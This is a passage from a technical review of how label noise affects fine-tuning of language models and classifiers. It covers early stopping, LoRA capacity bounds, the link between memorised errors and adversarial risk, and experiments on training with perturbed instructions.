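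Errors by real annotators are a bigger problem for the theory. *NoiseBench* (2024) compared real and simulated errors in name labels. Models memorised the simulated errors late, as in BERT, but began memorising the real ones immediately, with no separate early phase. Real annotators tend to repeat their mistakes, which would give those mistakes a shared direction.

### Choosing when to stop

If a model learns the shared pattern by epoch 3 and starts memorising at epoch 10, a developer can stop anywhere in between and lose little. Tänzer and colleagues concluded that for BERT the exact stopping point hardly matters, and that a fixed number of epochs can be enough. A fixed number isn't safe for every model, however. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, all the sentiment models trained for only three epochs, and Qwen2's accuracy still collapsed when 40% of the labels were flipped.

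Stopping early can also keep a model from learning rare correct examples, which are hard for it to distinguish from errors. BERT needed about 25 examples of a class before it predicted that class at all, and about 100 to predict it with some accuracy. A developer who stops training before the model memorises anything may therefore lose the unusual cases that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

A clean validation set gives the most reliable stopping point, but developers with noisy data often don't have one. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, show that under uniform noise a noisy validation set will do. The two-label formula for how often a classifier disagrees with noisy labels extends to $K$ labels. If the true error rate is $R$, the error rate on the noisy labels is

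$$R_{\text{noisy}} = \eta + \left(1 - \frac{K\eta}{K-1}\right) R$$

When the noise rate is below $(K-1)/K$, the factor in front of $R$ is positive, so the checkpoint with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest true error. The method is to set aside a random part of the noisy data, measure accuracy on it after every epoch, and keep the best checkpoint. Training stops when several epochs pass without an improvement.

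The held-out set has to be fairly large. With four labels and 40% noise, true error rates of 10% and 12% show up as 44.7% and 45.6%. On 1,000 held-out examples, each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Comparing checkpoints on the same examples reduces the uncertainty, but small improvements can still go undetected.

Toner and Storkey's guarantee doesn't extend to uneven noise in general, although the method also worked with it in their tests on image datasets. The method can't protect against a consistent error, because the held-out labels contain the same error and the model scores better on them by learning it.

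Other methods don't need a validation set. If the noise rate η is known, one rule is to stop when the training error falls to η, which is the error of a model that has fitted all the right labels and none of the wrong ones. *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (2019) found that estimating the stopping point from the noise rate works less well than using clean validation data, because in practice models start fitting some wrong labels before they have fitted all the right ones. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) instead tracks changes in the model's predictions on the training set to detect when the model starts fitting mislabelled examples.

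Some networks don't need early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained image networks to tell cats from dogs. A fifth of the 7,000 training images were cars with random "cat" or "dog" labels. Smaller and shallower networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars. Large, deep networks reached their best accuracy after they had fitted every random label, and hardly declined afterwards. The result was similar when the random labels were on images of cats and dogs instead of cars.

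To explain this, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová exactly solved a simpler model, a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. One part of the similarity function captures the shared rule, and another lets the model fit individual labels. The ratio between the two determines whether test error is lowest before the model has fitted every label or only once it has. At one ratio, fitting every label, including the wrong ones, gives a lower test error than stopping early at any point. The theory doesn't explain how deep networks would arrive at such a ratio, and a fine-tuned language model may not do so. A developer can check whether accuracy on held-out data declines during training.

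### The capacity argument for LoRA

*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) gives three theoretical reasons why LoRA might resist errors. The first is limited capacity. For a weight matrix with $d$ outputs and $k$ inputs, a rank-$r$ adapter $BA$ has $r(d+k)$ trainable numbers, but $r^2$ of them are redundant, because multiplying $B$ by an invertible $r \times r$ matrix and $A$ by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. That leaves $r(d+k-r)$ degrees of freedom. If each training example imposes at least one independent constraint, the adapter can't fit every possible set of labels once there are more than $r(d+k-r)$ examples.

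Steele's second result is that the best rank falls as the noise rate rises. A higher rank can represent the true pattern more closely, but it also fits more accidents of the data. Steele writes the expected error as

$$O(r^{-2\alpha}) + O\!\left(\frac{rd}{n}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{\eta r d}{n}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ measures how quickly a low-rank approximation to the true pattern improves with rank. The error is lowest at

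$$r^* = O\!\left(\left(\frac{n}{d(1+\eta)}\right)^{1/(2\alpha+1)}\right)$$

In this formula, noise has only a small effect on the best rank. With $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, which Steele considers common, going from clean labels to 40% noise lowers it by 6–11%, for example from 8 to a little over 7. Steele found a best rank of about 8 at 30% noise, but a sweep at one noise level can't show whether the best rank falls as noise rises.

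The third result separates clean learning from memorisation in time. The changeover comes around

$$t^* = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma\sigma_r}\log\frac{1}{\eta}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\sigma_r$ the strength of the weakest clean pattern that the adapter can represent. Training mostly fits clean examples before $t^*/2$ and noisy ones after $2t^*$. In Steele's experiments, the loss on correct examples did fall first, and adapters of higher rank memorised errors sooner. Read literally, though, the formula predicts the opposite effect of rank. A higher rank takes in weaker patterns, which lowers $\sigma_r$ and makes $t^*$ later.

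All three results rest on simplifying assumptions. The capacity bound assumes the inputs are in general position, meaning they have no special alignment. It proves only that some set of labels cannot be fitted, which may not be the set in a given dataset. It also suits exact outputs better than classification, where the right label only has to score highest. The rank formula is exact only for squared loss. The timing result assumes that the network is nearly linear around its starting weights and that the clean patterns have clearly different strengths.

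### The bound on a real model

For a matrix with $d = k = 4096$ and an adapter of rank 8, the bound is $8 \times (4096 + 4096 - 8) = 65{,}472$ constraints. Developers usually adapt many matrices at once. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices of this size and three larger feed-forward matrices. The bounds for all 224 matrices add up to about 20 million. This sum is only a rough guide because the theorem covers a single matrix.

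The table compares these limits with two datasets, assuming that a written answer has 300 tokens.

| What must be fitted | Constraints | Compared with one matrix | Compared with all 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 class labels | 10,000 | 15% of the limit | 0.05% of the limit |
| 100,000 class labels | 100,000 | 1.5 times the limit | 0.5% of the limit |
| 10,000 written answers | 3 million | 46 times the limit | 15% of the limit |
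| 100,000 written answers | 30 million | 458 times the limit | 1.5 times the limit |

Both datasets contain far fewer examples than the limit for the whole adapter. Only the larger one contains more tokens than the limit, and most of its tokens follow from grammar, the prompt or the preceding words, so the adapter doesn't need to store them individually. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, the adapter would need to store at most about 3 million tokens to memorise those answers. The limit therefore can't explain any resistance to noise in datasets of this size.

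Direct measurements also suggest that small adapters have enough capacity to memorise wrong labels. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on random token sequences, which a model can learn only by memorising, and found that LoRA stores 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, but if the lower figure also holds for Llama-2-7B, a rank-8 adapter on all 224 matrices could store about 40 million bits. Memorising 10,000 random binary labels takes 10,000 bits, or one four-thousandth of that. Adapters on the attention matrices alone stored much less per parameter, so capacity depends on an adapter's placement as well as its size.

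Tan and colleagues also inserted random two-digit secrets into the answers of a training set, and a model trained on it using SFT with LoRA stored 92% of the information in the secrets. A randomly wrong label is much like one of these secrets, because nothing in the prompt predicts it.

Capacity can still run out when the adapter is small or there is a lot to store. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that LoRA can store only a limited number of facts, and that a higher rank raises the limit. Steele trained adapters on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, for 50 epochs using AG News, a set of news items with four topic labels. At high noise rates, ranks 2 and 4 couldn't fit all the labels, while ranks 32 and 64 came close even at 40% noise. Those adapters covered only two small attention matrices per layer, so the result is weak evidence about a 7-billion-parameter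 model with adapters throughout.

### Finding errors with two adapters

Steele uses the difference between ranks to find mislabelled examples, in a method called RACT. It trains two adapters on the same noisy data, by default with ranks 4 and 16, and computes for each example

$$d_i = L_{\text{high}}(x_i, \tilde y_i) - L_{\text{low}}(x_i, \tilde y_i)$$

where $L_{\text{high}}$ and $L_{\text{low}}$ are the losses of the two models on the given label. Both should fit a correct label well, so $d_i$ should be near zero. If only the higher-rank adapter has memorised a wrong label, $d_i$ is clearly negative. RACT flags every example below a chosen threshold, and the developer can then retrain without them.

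On AG News with 30% uniform noise, RACT scored an F1 of 91.1%. About 91% of the examples it flagged were wrong, and it found about 91% of the wrong ones. In a dataset of 100,000 examples with the same noise rate, it would miss about 2,700 errors and flag a similar number of correct examples. F1 was lower on film reviews (79.6%) and CIFAR-10 images (64.9%). It was also lower on AG News at other noise rates, at 78.7% for 20% noise and 82.2% for 40% in single runs, possibly because the threshold suited 30% noise best. Changing the threshold alone moved F1 between 78.5% and 90.3%, and setting it well requires either some examples with known labels or a good estimate of the noise rate.

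Finding the errors didn't produce a better classifier. On AG News at 30% noise, RACT reached 91.46% accuracy, while a single LoRA adapter trained with ordinary cross-entropy reached 91.53%. On film reviews, RACT scored 86.5% and the single adapter scored 88.0%.

The capacity theory may not explain why RACT works, either. It requires more wrong labels than the small adapter can hold and fewer than the large one can. If Steele used all 120,000 AG News training items, 30% noise gives 36,000 wrong labels. The limits for one DistilBERT matrix are about 6,100 and 24,300, both too low to hold every error. Added up over the 12 adapted matrices, they are about 73,500 and 291,800, both high enough. A difference in learning speed would also make $d_i$ negative, and a developer wouldn't need a second adapter to make use of that difference. Tänzer and colleagues found wrong labels in their name-marking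 data with an F1 above 90% by grouping BERT's training losses into two clusters.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

The best experimental support for LoRA comes from experiments on BERT. In *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on SST-5 (five grades of sentiment) and BANKING77 (77 kinds of customer request). For each method, they reported the peak test accuracy during training and the average test accuracy over the last few epochs.

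| Task and uniform noise rate | Full fine-tuning, peak | Full fine-tuning, last epochs | LoRA, peak | LoRA, last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, 20% | 51.3 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 49.5 |
| SST-5, 40% | 50.6 | 42.9 | 50.2 | 47.5 |
| SST-5, 60% | 47.9 | 35.5 | 48.2 | 46.1 |
| BANKING77, 20% | 88.8 | 83.4 | 89.2 | 88.3 |
| BANKING77, 40% | 84.3 | 72.6 | 86.8 | 85.8 |
| BANKING77, 60% | 78.2 | 58.5 | 81.9 | 77.5 |

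LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning is largest at the end of training, where it reaches 19 points on BANKING77 with 60% noise. The two methods' peak scores differ by less than 1 point on SST-5 and by up to 3.7 points on BANKING77, so a developer who stops full fine-tuning at the right time would get most of LoRA's benefit. The peaks somewhat overstate what a developer could achieve, because they come from the test set, which a developer wouldn't have.

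LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning nearly disappeared when the errors depended on the text, as real ones often do. On SST-5 with 60% noise of this kind, LoRA's accuracy averaged 39.8% over the last epochs, compared with 38.9% for full fine-tuning. LoRA also fitted the correct examples less well when the data contained errors. To counter this, Kim and colleagues built CleaR, which uses the training loss to estimate how likely each label is to be correct and lets doubtful examples bypass the adapter in randomly selected layers. On BANKING77 with 60% noise, CleaR raised LoRA's accuracy late in training from 77.5% to 83.5%.

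GPT-2 showed no such benefit from LoRA. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, full fine-tuning scored 75.5% on sentiment with 40% of the labels flipped, and LoRA scored 73.9%. The flips were those with the most influence on the model, which made the test harsher than Kim and colleagues' test with random flips. GPT-2 also trained for only three epochs, which may have been too few for LoRA's late advantage to appear. The 1.6-point difference is too small to show which method is better, given how much the random seed changed Llama-2's results at the same noise rate.

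The larger models' results in that study give a stronger reason not to rely on adapters. Qwen2's collapse and the worst Llama-2 run both happened with LoRA, at ranks 8 and 32. Llama-2's adapter had about 80 million trainable parameters for 10,000 one-word labels, or about 8,000 per label. A fair comparison of both methods on a current model would need several seeds and a tuned learning rate for each, with accuracy recorded throughout training to distinguish slower memorisation from a better final model.

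## Why fitting wrong labels can make predictions fragile

A model can fit every wrong label in its training set and still answer nearly all ordinary test questions correctly, but those questions seldom include the inputs closest to the memorised errors. Experiments on image classifiers and proofs for simple models show that fitting random errors can leave many inputs a small change away from a wrong prediction. Few studies have directly tested whether fine-tuned language models become fragile to rewording in the same way, so this is only an inference.

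### Benign overfitting

Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including the wrong ones. Classical statistics predicts that a model that interpolates noisy data will do badly on new data. Large neural networks often do well anyway, which researchers call benign overfitting. This may not happen on every dataset. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all the work on benign overfitting in neural networks concerns data with far more dimensions than examples.

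For example, the addition models that Du and colleagues trained still solved nearly all new sums after memorising the 5% of training sums with wrong answers. The changes inside the models were very local. One training example gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Before the model memorised this answer, one of its neurons responded strongly to sums in certain ranges, including this one. Afterwards, the neuron's overall pattern was much the same, but its activation on this sum had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. When Du and colleagues restored the activations from before memorisation, the model could no longer reproduce many of the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new sums rose to 100%.

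### What the test score misses

Suppose a company fine-tunes a classifier on customer messages, and 50 of them are near-identical requests to reset a password. With 5% uniform noise, the chance that at least one of the 50 has a wrong label is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. In that case, a model that fits all 50 labels gets at least one message wrong, and a small edit can turn any of the others into a message it gets wrong. If the model errs only on the exact wording of the mislabelled messages, a test set of ordinary messages will almost never reveal the error.

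Someone who searches for inputs the model gets wrong is much more likely to find one than someone who tests inputs at random. Researchers measure this vulnerability as adversarial risk, the probability that a randomly drawn input lies within a fixed distance of one the model gets wrong. Ordinary test error is the same quantity with the distance set to zero, so adversarial risk is never lower than test error.

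In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) used a simple dataset to show that a network can have low test error but high error under attack. They made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, then flipped some of the labels. They trained a small network and attacked it with a search that could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. With little pixel noise, the images were too alike for the network to memorise individual labels, and it resisted the attack. When the pixel noise was increased, the network fitted every wrong label. At one setting, its error under attack jumped even though its test error stayed close to zero over a range of label-noise rates.

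The network's internal representations fit this explanation. Attacked images of a 0 mostly ended up near training images of a 0 mislabeled as 1. Far fewer attacks succeeded if training stopped after 20 iterations, when the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones, than if it ran for 160. But Sanyal and colleagues found that removing wrong labels isn't enough to make a network robust.

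Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, makes individual errors harder to memorise. Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 15% of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. An ordinary network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training labels, 994 of them randomised. If the training set had the usual 60,000 images, about 8,100 labels were wrong, so even this network memorised most of them. Adversarial training also kept networks from fitting rare correct examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it lowered accuracy on unaltered test images from 95.3% to 81.6% at the strongest setting.

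### The theorem on label noise and adversarial risk

Sanyal and colleagues proved that fitting random errors makes a classifier vulnerable, but they assumed that much of the data lies in dense clusters that each contain only one true class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed that assumption. Their theorem covers two labels. Let $f^*$ be the true labelling rule, $f$ the trained classifier and $\mu$ the distribution of the inputs. If an attacker can move an input by a distance of at most $\rho$, the adversarial risk is

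$$R_\rho(f) = P_{x \sim \mu}\left[\text{some } z \text{ within distance } \rho \text{ of } x \text{ has } f(z) \neq f^*(x)\right]$$

Now choose any bounded region $C$ of the input space, and let $\mu(C)$ be the share of inputs that fall in it. The covering number $N$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ that together cover $C$. The training set has $m$ examples, each with its label flipped with probability $\eta$, and $\delta$ is the chance of failure that one is willing to accept. If

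$$m \geq \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all $m$ labels has

$$R_\rho(f) \geq \frac{\mu(C)}{4}$$

The guarantee holds for any type of model and any training method.

The proof covers $C$ with $N$ balls of radius $\rho/2$. One of the two classes makes up at least half of the inputs in $C$. If we discard every ball that holds less than $1/(2N)$ of that class, we lose less than half of the class, so the remaining balls hold at least a quarter of the inputs in $C$. When $m$ is as large as the theorem requires, each remaining ball very probably contains a training example of that class with a flipped label. The classifier fits the flipped label, so it is wrong at that point. Any two points in a ball are at most $\rho$ apart, so an attacker can reach the error from every input in the ball.

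For example, let $C$ contain all the inputs, so that $\mu(C) = 1$, and take $N = 1{,}000$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Then $8N/\eta$ is 160,000 and $\ln 40{,}000$ is about 10.6, so the theorem needs about 1.7 million examples. With that many, the adversarial risk is at least 1/4 with probability 95%. The number is large because even the sparsest ball that counts must contain a flipped label. The chance that it doesn't is at most 1 in 40,000, which adds up to at most 2.5% over 1,000 balls. The other 2.5% of $\delta$ covers the chance that the training set has too few examples of the class.

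A much smaller dataset is enough if part of it is densely packed. Suppose a tenth of all customer messages are similar enough to fit in one ball. Then $N = 1$ and $\mu(C) = 0.1$, and about 5,900 examples guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 2.5%.

### How far the guarantee reaches

For image data, the theorem requires an impractically large sample. The number of balls grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and an MNIST digit has 784 pixels. For $\rho = 0.2$, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem needs at least $10^{784}$ examples. (The balls here are cubes with sides of 0.2, so an exact count gives about $10^{548}$ of them, which is still far too many.) Yet networks trained on about 50,000 digits show a strong effect.

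No proof can give a much stronger result without further assumptions. For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, Paleka and Sanyal constructed a classifier that fits $1.01^d$ noisy examples, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and has almost no adversarial risk when $d$ is large. The risk is so low because the classifier is wrong only at the mislabelled points, and hardly any new inputs lie close to a training example.

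Real networks generalise from their training examples, so they are unlikely to confine each error to a single point. Paleka and Sanyal show how this can cause harm, using data on a line in a plane and a type of classifier whose wrong region is narrow on the line but spreads out just above it, like the top of a T. A small shift off the line then moves many correctly classified points into the wrong region, so a few wrong labels can make a large share of the data vulnerable. They conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, the number of examples needed for this effect grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions and neurons.

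For linear regression, Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that fitting noise has this effect. A linear model with weights $\hat\theta$ predicts $x^\top \hat\theta$, so moving the input by a distance $\alpha$ can change the prediction by up to $\alpha \lVert \hat\theta \rVert$, where $\lVert \hat\theta \rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. The adversarial risk, here measured as squared error, therefore satisfies

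$$R^{\text{adv}}_\alpha \geq R^{\text{std}} + \alpha^2\, \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat\theta \rVert^2$$

where $R^{\text{std}}$ is the ordinary error and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over possible training labels and true weights. In benign overfitting, the model fits the noise using many directions along which ordinary inputs barely vary. This hardly affects ordinary predictions, but it makes the weight vector long, and an attacker can push an input along exactly those directions. As the number of examples grows, the ordinary error goes to zero while the adversarial risk grows without limit.

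The noise causes the harm in this model. Without label noise, the fitted weight vector is never longer than the true one, and the model stays robust. Penalising large weights doesn't fully solve the problem, because under some further conditions no penalty strength keeps both kinds of error small. Hao and Zhang prove similar results for two-layer networks that stay nearly linear around their starting weights.

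Human annotators' errors seem to harm robustness less than uniform noise does. Paleka and Sanyal trained image networks to fit all the labels in human-relabelled versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in which about 9% and 40% of the labels were wrong. On both datasets, uniform noise at the same rate left the network more vulnerable to attack. With the human labels for CIFAR-10, the network was almost as robust as with clean ones. Annotators tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours, so each error makes fewer inputs vulnerable. However, human errors often harm accuracy more than uniform noise does, because systematic errors are usually more harmful to accuracy. A dataset's effect on test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its effect on robustness.

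Comparisons between networks also give mixed results. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) found some that resisted attacks but coped badly with noisy labels, and others that did the opposite.

### From images to instructions

Instruction tuning often makes only one pass over the data, so a model may fit few of its wrong targets. The proof relies only on the wrong labels the model has fitted, so if the model had fitted a random tenth of them, the worked example would need 17 million examples instead of 1.7 million. Small datasets and many epochs bring a model closer to fitting every training target, and the adapters that stored 92% of the information in random secrets show that SFT can memorise a great deal.

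Distance is also harder to define for text than for images. An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but the smallest edit to a prompt replaces a character, and adding the word "not" can reverse the right answer. A sensible measure would count only edits that leave the right answer unchanged. Even then, a 20-word prompt with two acceptable substitutes for each word has $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible wordings. Training data can cover only a tiny part of such a space, except where examples are densely packed, as with templated or near-duplicate prompts.

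Adversarial risk is also a stricter measure than the usual paraphrase tests of language models. A prompt is vulnerable if even one nearby wording fails, but a paraphrase test includes only a few wordings. Suppose one acceptable wording in 10,000 triggers a memorised error for each prompt. A test with eight random paraphrases per prompt would find the error for about one prompt in 1,250, so the model could have a very high adversarial risk and still score very well on the test.

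Memorised errors in language models may well be this narrow. Du and colleagues cite earlier findings that small edits to a prompt can disrupt memorised answers. They suggest that the model then gives the right answer, which it was already computing. This would usually benefit a user who rewords a question.

Label noise might also make a model fragile without any memorisation, because it narrows the right answer's lead in probability over the wrong one. With two labels and 40% uniform noise, a lead of 98 percentage points shrinks to about 20. A real model's estimates vary somewhat with the wording, and a change too small to overturn a lead of 98 points could overturn one of 20.

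### Direct tests

A direct test would fine-tune copies of one model on clean and noisy labels, then compare how often each copy changes its answer after a harmless edit to the input. Published experiments tend to include only half of this test. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* varied the labels but scored its models on ordinary test inputs. Khan and Misri took all their test items from the generator that wrote the training data, so they did not test any other style of phrasing.

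Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, came closest. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model has to work out who is which. Most training sets had 1,000 puzzles, and on the easier ones the models came close to fitting every answer. Xie and colleagues then altered the puzzles slightly and computed a memorisation score:

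$$\text{LiMem} = \frac{\text{puzzles solved} - \text{puzzles solved both before and after the change}}{\text{all puzzles}}$$

A model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but only 40 of them after the change as well, scores 0.5.

On training puzzles with eight people, the memorisation score reached about 0.5. Changing a puzzle's logic usually did more harm than rewording it. Swapping the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, did the most harm, and Llama3-8B scored about 0.8 on that change. All the training answers were correct, so these results show that a model can fit its training data and still be fragile, but they don't show that wrong labels make it more fragile. In one respect, longer training made Llama3-8B more consistent, because it failed a smaller share of its solved training puzzles after they were changed, although its memorisation score rose.

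Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned models on wrong answers. Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer misidentified at least one person, perhaps because most of these answers were still partly right. GPT-4o-mini, trained on five-person puzzles, improved when at most half the answers were wrong, but not when all were. Xie and colleagues measured these models' accuracy, and testing the models on the altered puzzles as well would supply much of the missing evidence.

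Studies of "robustness" often measure whether a model stays accurate despite wrong training labels, not whether it gives the same answer when a prompt is edited. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) flipped 30% of the sentiment labels in the training data. The average accuracy of BERT-style models fell from 94.3% to 80.4%, while that of older recurrent networks fell only from 86.3% to 82.9%. *Robust Fine-tuning via Perturbation and Interpolation from In-batch Instances* (2022) tests both kinds of robustness, but separately. Its method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4.1 points on deliberately altered film reviews and also held up better when some training labels were wrong.

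Any test of whether wrong labels make predictions fragile needs a control model trained on clean labels, because instruction tuning on clean data can also lower robustness. *RIFF* (2024) generated eight paraphrases of each test input in six classification datasets and found that models fine-tuned in three common ways were not robust to them. Adding paraphrases to the training data helped.

The control also needs several random seeds, because in Khan and Misri's clean runs, changing only the seed changed the model's answer on 9.5% of the test items. The comparison should use only prompts that both models answer correctly in their original wording. Otherwise, a noisy model's lower accuracy could be mistaken for fragility.

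## Training on corrupted instructions

Errors in prompts usually do much less harm than wrong answers, and they might make a model less fragile, because it learns to give the same answer to slightly different inputs. Experiments with language models show such a benefit, but it is mostly smaller than one percentage point. It seems more effective to repair a damaged prompt before the model answers it, at least on simple classification tasks.

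### Input noise as a penalty on slope

The theoretical case for noisy inputs comes from Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. Take a network $f$ that predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$. At each training step, add to $x$ a small random vector $\varepsilon$ whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. For small noise, the prediction becomes

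$$f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon^\top \nabla f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top H \varepsilon$$

where $\nabla f$ is the slope of the function and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. Now put this into the squared loss and average over the noise. Terms with a single $\varepsilon$ average to zero, and to order $\sigma^2$ the result is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\right] \approx (f(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert \nabla f(x)\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 (f(x)-y)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$$

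The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is a penalty on steep slopes. The third term is awkward because it has no lower bound. Bishop showed that it drops out during training because, near the best fit, $f(x)$ is the average of the targets for $x$, so the errors $f(x)-y$ cancel. *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) removes the same term by assuming that the model fits every target exactly.

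Training with small input noise therefore favours functions that are flat around the training examples. For a straight line with slope 3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is $0.01 \times 9 = 0.09$. For a linear model with many inputs, the penalty is $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of the weight vector. Long weight vectors made Hao and Zhang's linear models vulnerable after they had fitted noisy labels, so input noise counteracts one kind of damage that noisy labels cause.

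The result doesn't carry over neatly to text, because even the smallest edit to a prompt is a discrete jump, and the slope at the original prompt gives no information about the right answer after the jump. Language models also train on cross-entropy instead of squared loss. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) gives the penalty for a general loss, which depends on the second derivatives of the loss, not just on the slope of the function.

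Even continuous noise has a problem in high dimensions. Real data tend to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the surrounding space, and Jacobsen and colleagues point out that random noise is almost perpendicular to that surface. The noise therefore flattens the function mostly in directions in which real inputs never vary. This may help against an attacker who can move an input in any direction, but it helps less when a user rewords a question.

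Input noise in text is probably better viewed as extra training data. Training a model to give the same kind of answer to many damaged versions of an instruction should make it less likely to rely on any one word.

### Six ways to damage an instruction

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras tested this idea in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (October 2025). They combined three instruction datasets into one set of 122,806 examples: 52,002 with answers from GPT-4, 55,793 from a collection of language tasks, and 15,011 written by people. They corrupted only the instructions, leaving the accompanying text and target answers intact.

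| Perturbation | What it does |
|---|---|
| Delete stop words | Removes words such as "the" and "of", so "Translate the sentence into French" becomes "Translate sentence French" |
| Shuffle words | Changes the order of 25% of the words |
| Delete words | Removes 25% of the words at random |
| Replace words | Swaps 25% of the words for BERT's guesses at what fits |
| Insert words | Adds words chosen by BERT at about a quarter of the positions |
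| Misspell words | Puts a typo in 25% of the words |

They made five versions of the training set, with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the instructions perturbed and the perturbations split equally among the six kinds of damage. They fine-tuned four open models from 2024 on each version: Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. Each model was trained for one epoch with LoRA adapters, using a memory-saving form of LoRA for the two large models.

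The tests were MMLU, Big-Bench Hard (BBH, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks) and GSM8K (school maths word problems). Each test also came in five versions, with the same shares of perturbed instructions. The table gives the scores when every test instruction was perturbed. On BBH and GSM8K, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Test and model | Untuned | Tuned on clean instructions | Half perturbed | All perturbed |
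|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen 7B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| MMLU, Llama 8B | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| MMLU, Qwen 72B | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| MMLU, Llama 70B | 68.5 | 71.4 | 71.6 | 72.8 |
| BBH, Qwen 7B | 54.9 | 50.6 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| BBH, Llama 8B | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
| BBH, Qwen 72B | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| BBH, Llama 70B | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 7B | 42.7 | 44.6 | 44.5 | 45.1 |
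| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 30.5 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 72B | 53.0 | 55.0 | 55.5 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K, Llama 70B | 43.9 | 47.5 | 47.6 | 48.8 |

### One clear case and many small differences

Fine-tuning on clean data made Qwen 7B more brittle on BBH. When every test instruction was perturbed, its score fell from 54.9 before fine-tuning to 50.6 after. An ordinary test would have shown no such drop, because with intact instructions the model scored 66.7 before and 66.8 after. When half of the training instructions were perturbed, the model scored 54.8 on the perturbed test, almost the same as before fine-tuning.

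All four versions of Qwen 7B trained on noisy instructions beat the clean-tuned version on this test, so the result is unlikely to come from one lucky run. However, the result depends on how the model answers. When Qwen 7B had to answer directly, without written reasoning, perturbing the test instructions lowered the untuned model's score by 16.5 points and the clean-tuned model's by only 7.3, so clean fine-tuning made the model less brittle. Noisy fine-tuning was no better in this setting. With every test instruction perturbed, the clean-tuned model scored 43.2, and the model trained with half its instructions perturbed scored 41.9.

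The other differences are small. Compared with clean tuning, perturbing every training instruction raised the score in ten of the twelve rows, but by more than one point in only three. The median gain was 0.5 points. The MMLU prompts in the table included five solved examples, which show a model what to do even if the instruction is garbled. Without these examples, the gains were just as small, at most 1.2 points.

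*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* calls the benefits for the two large models substantial, which seems overstated. Llama 70B gained 0.7 to 1.4 points on all three tests. Qwen 72B gained at most 0.9 points and nothing on BBH, where perturbed instructions still lowered its score by about 13 points after either kind of tuning.

Some of these differences may come from variation between training runs, not from the noise. The study reports standard deviations over three runs, but for intact MMLU prompts they are all 0.0, which suggests that the runs repeated only the test, not the training. Llama 8B's scores on intact BBH prompts are also erratic, at 63.0, 66.0, 62.7, 62.9 and 66.2 as the perturbed share of the training set rises from 0 to 100%. No plausible effect of noise follows that pattern, and the jumps are larger than nearly every gain in the table.

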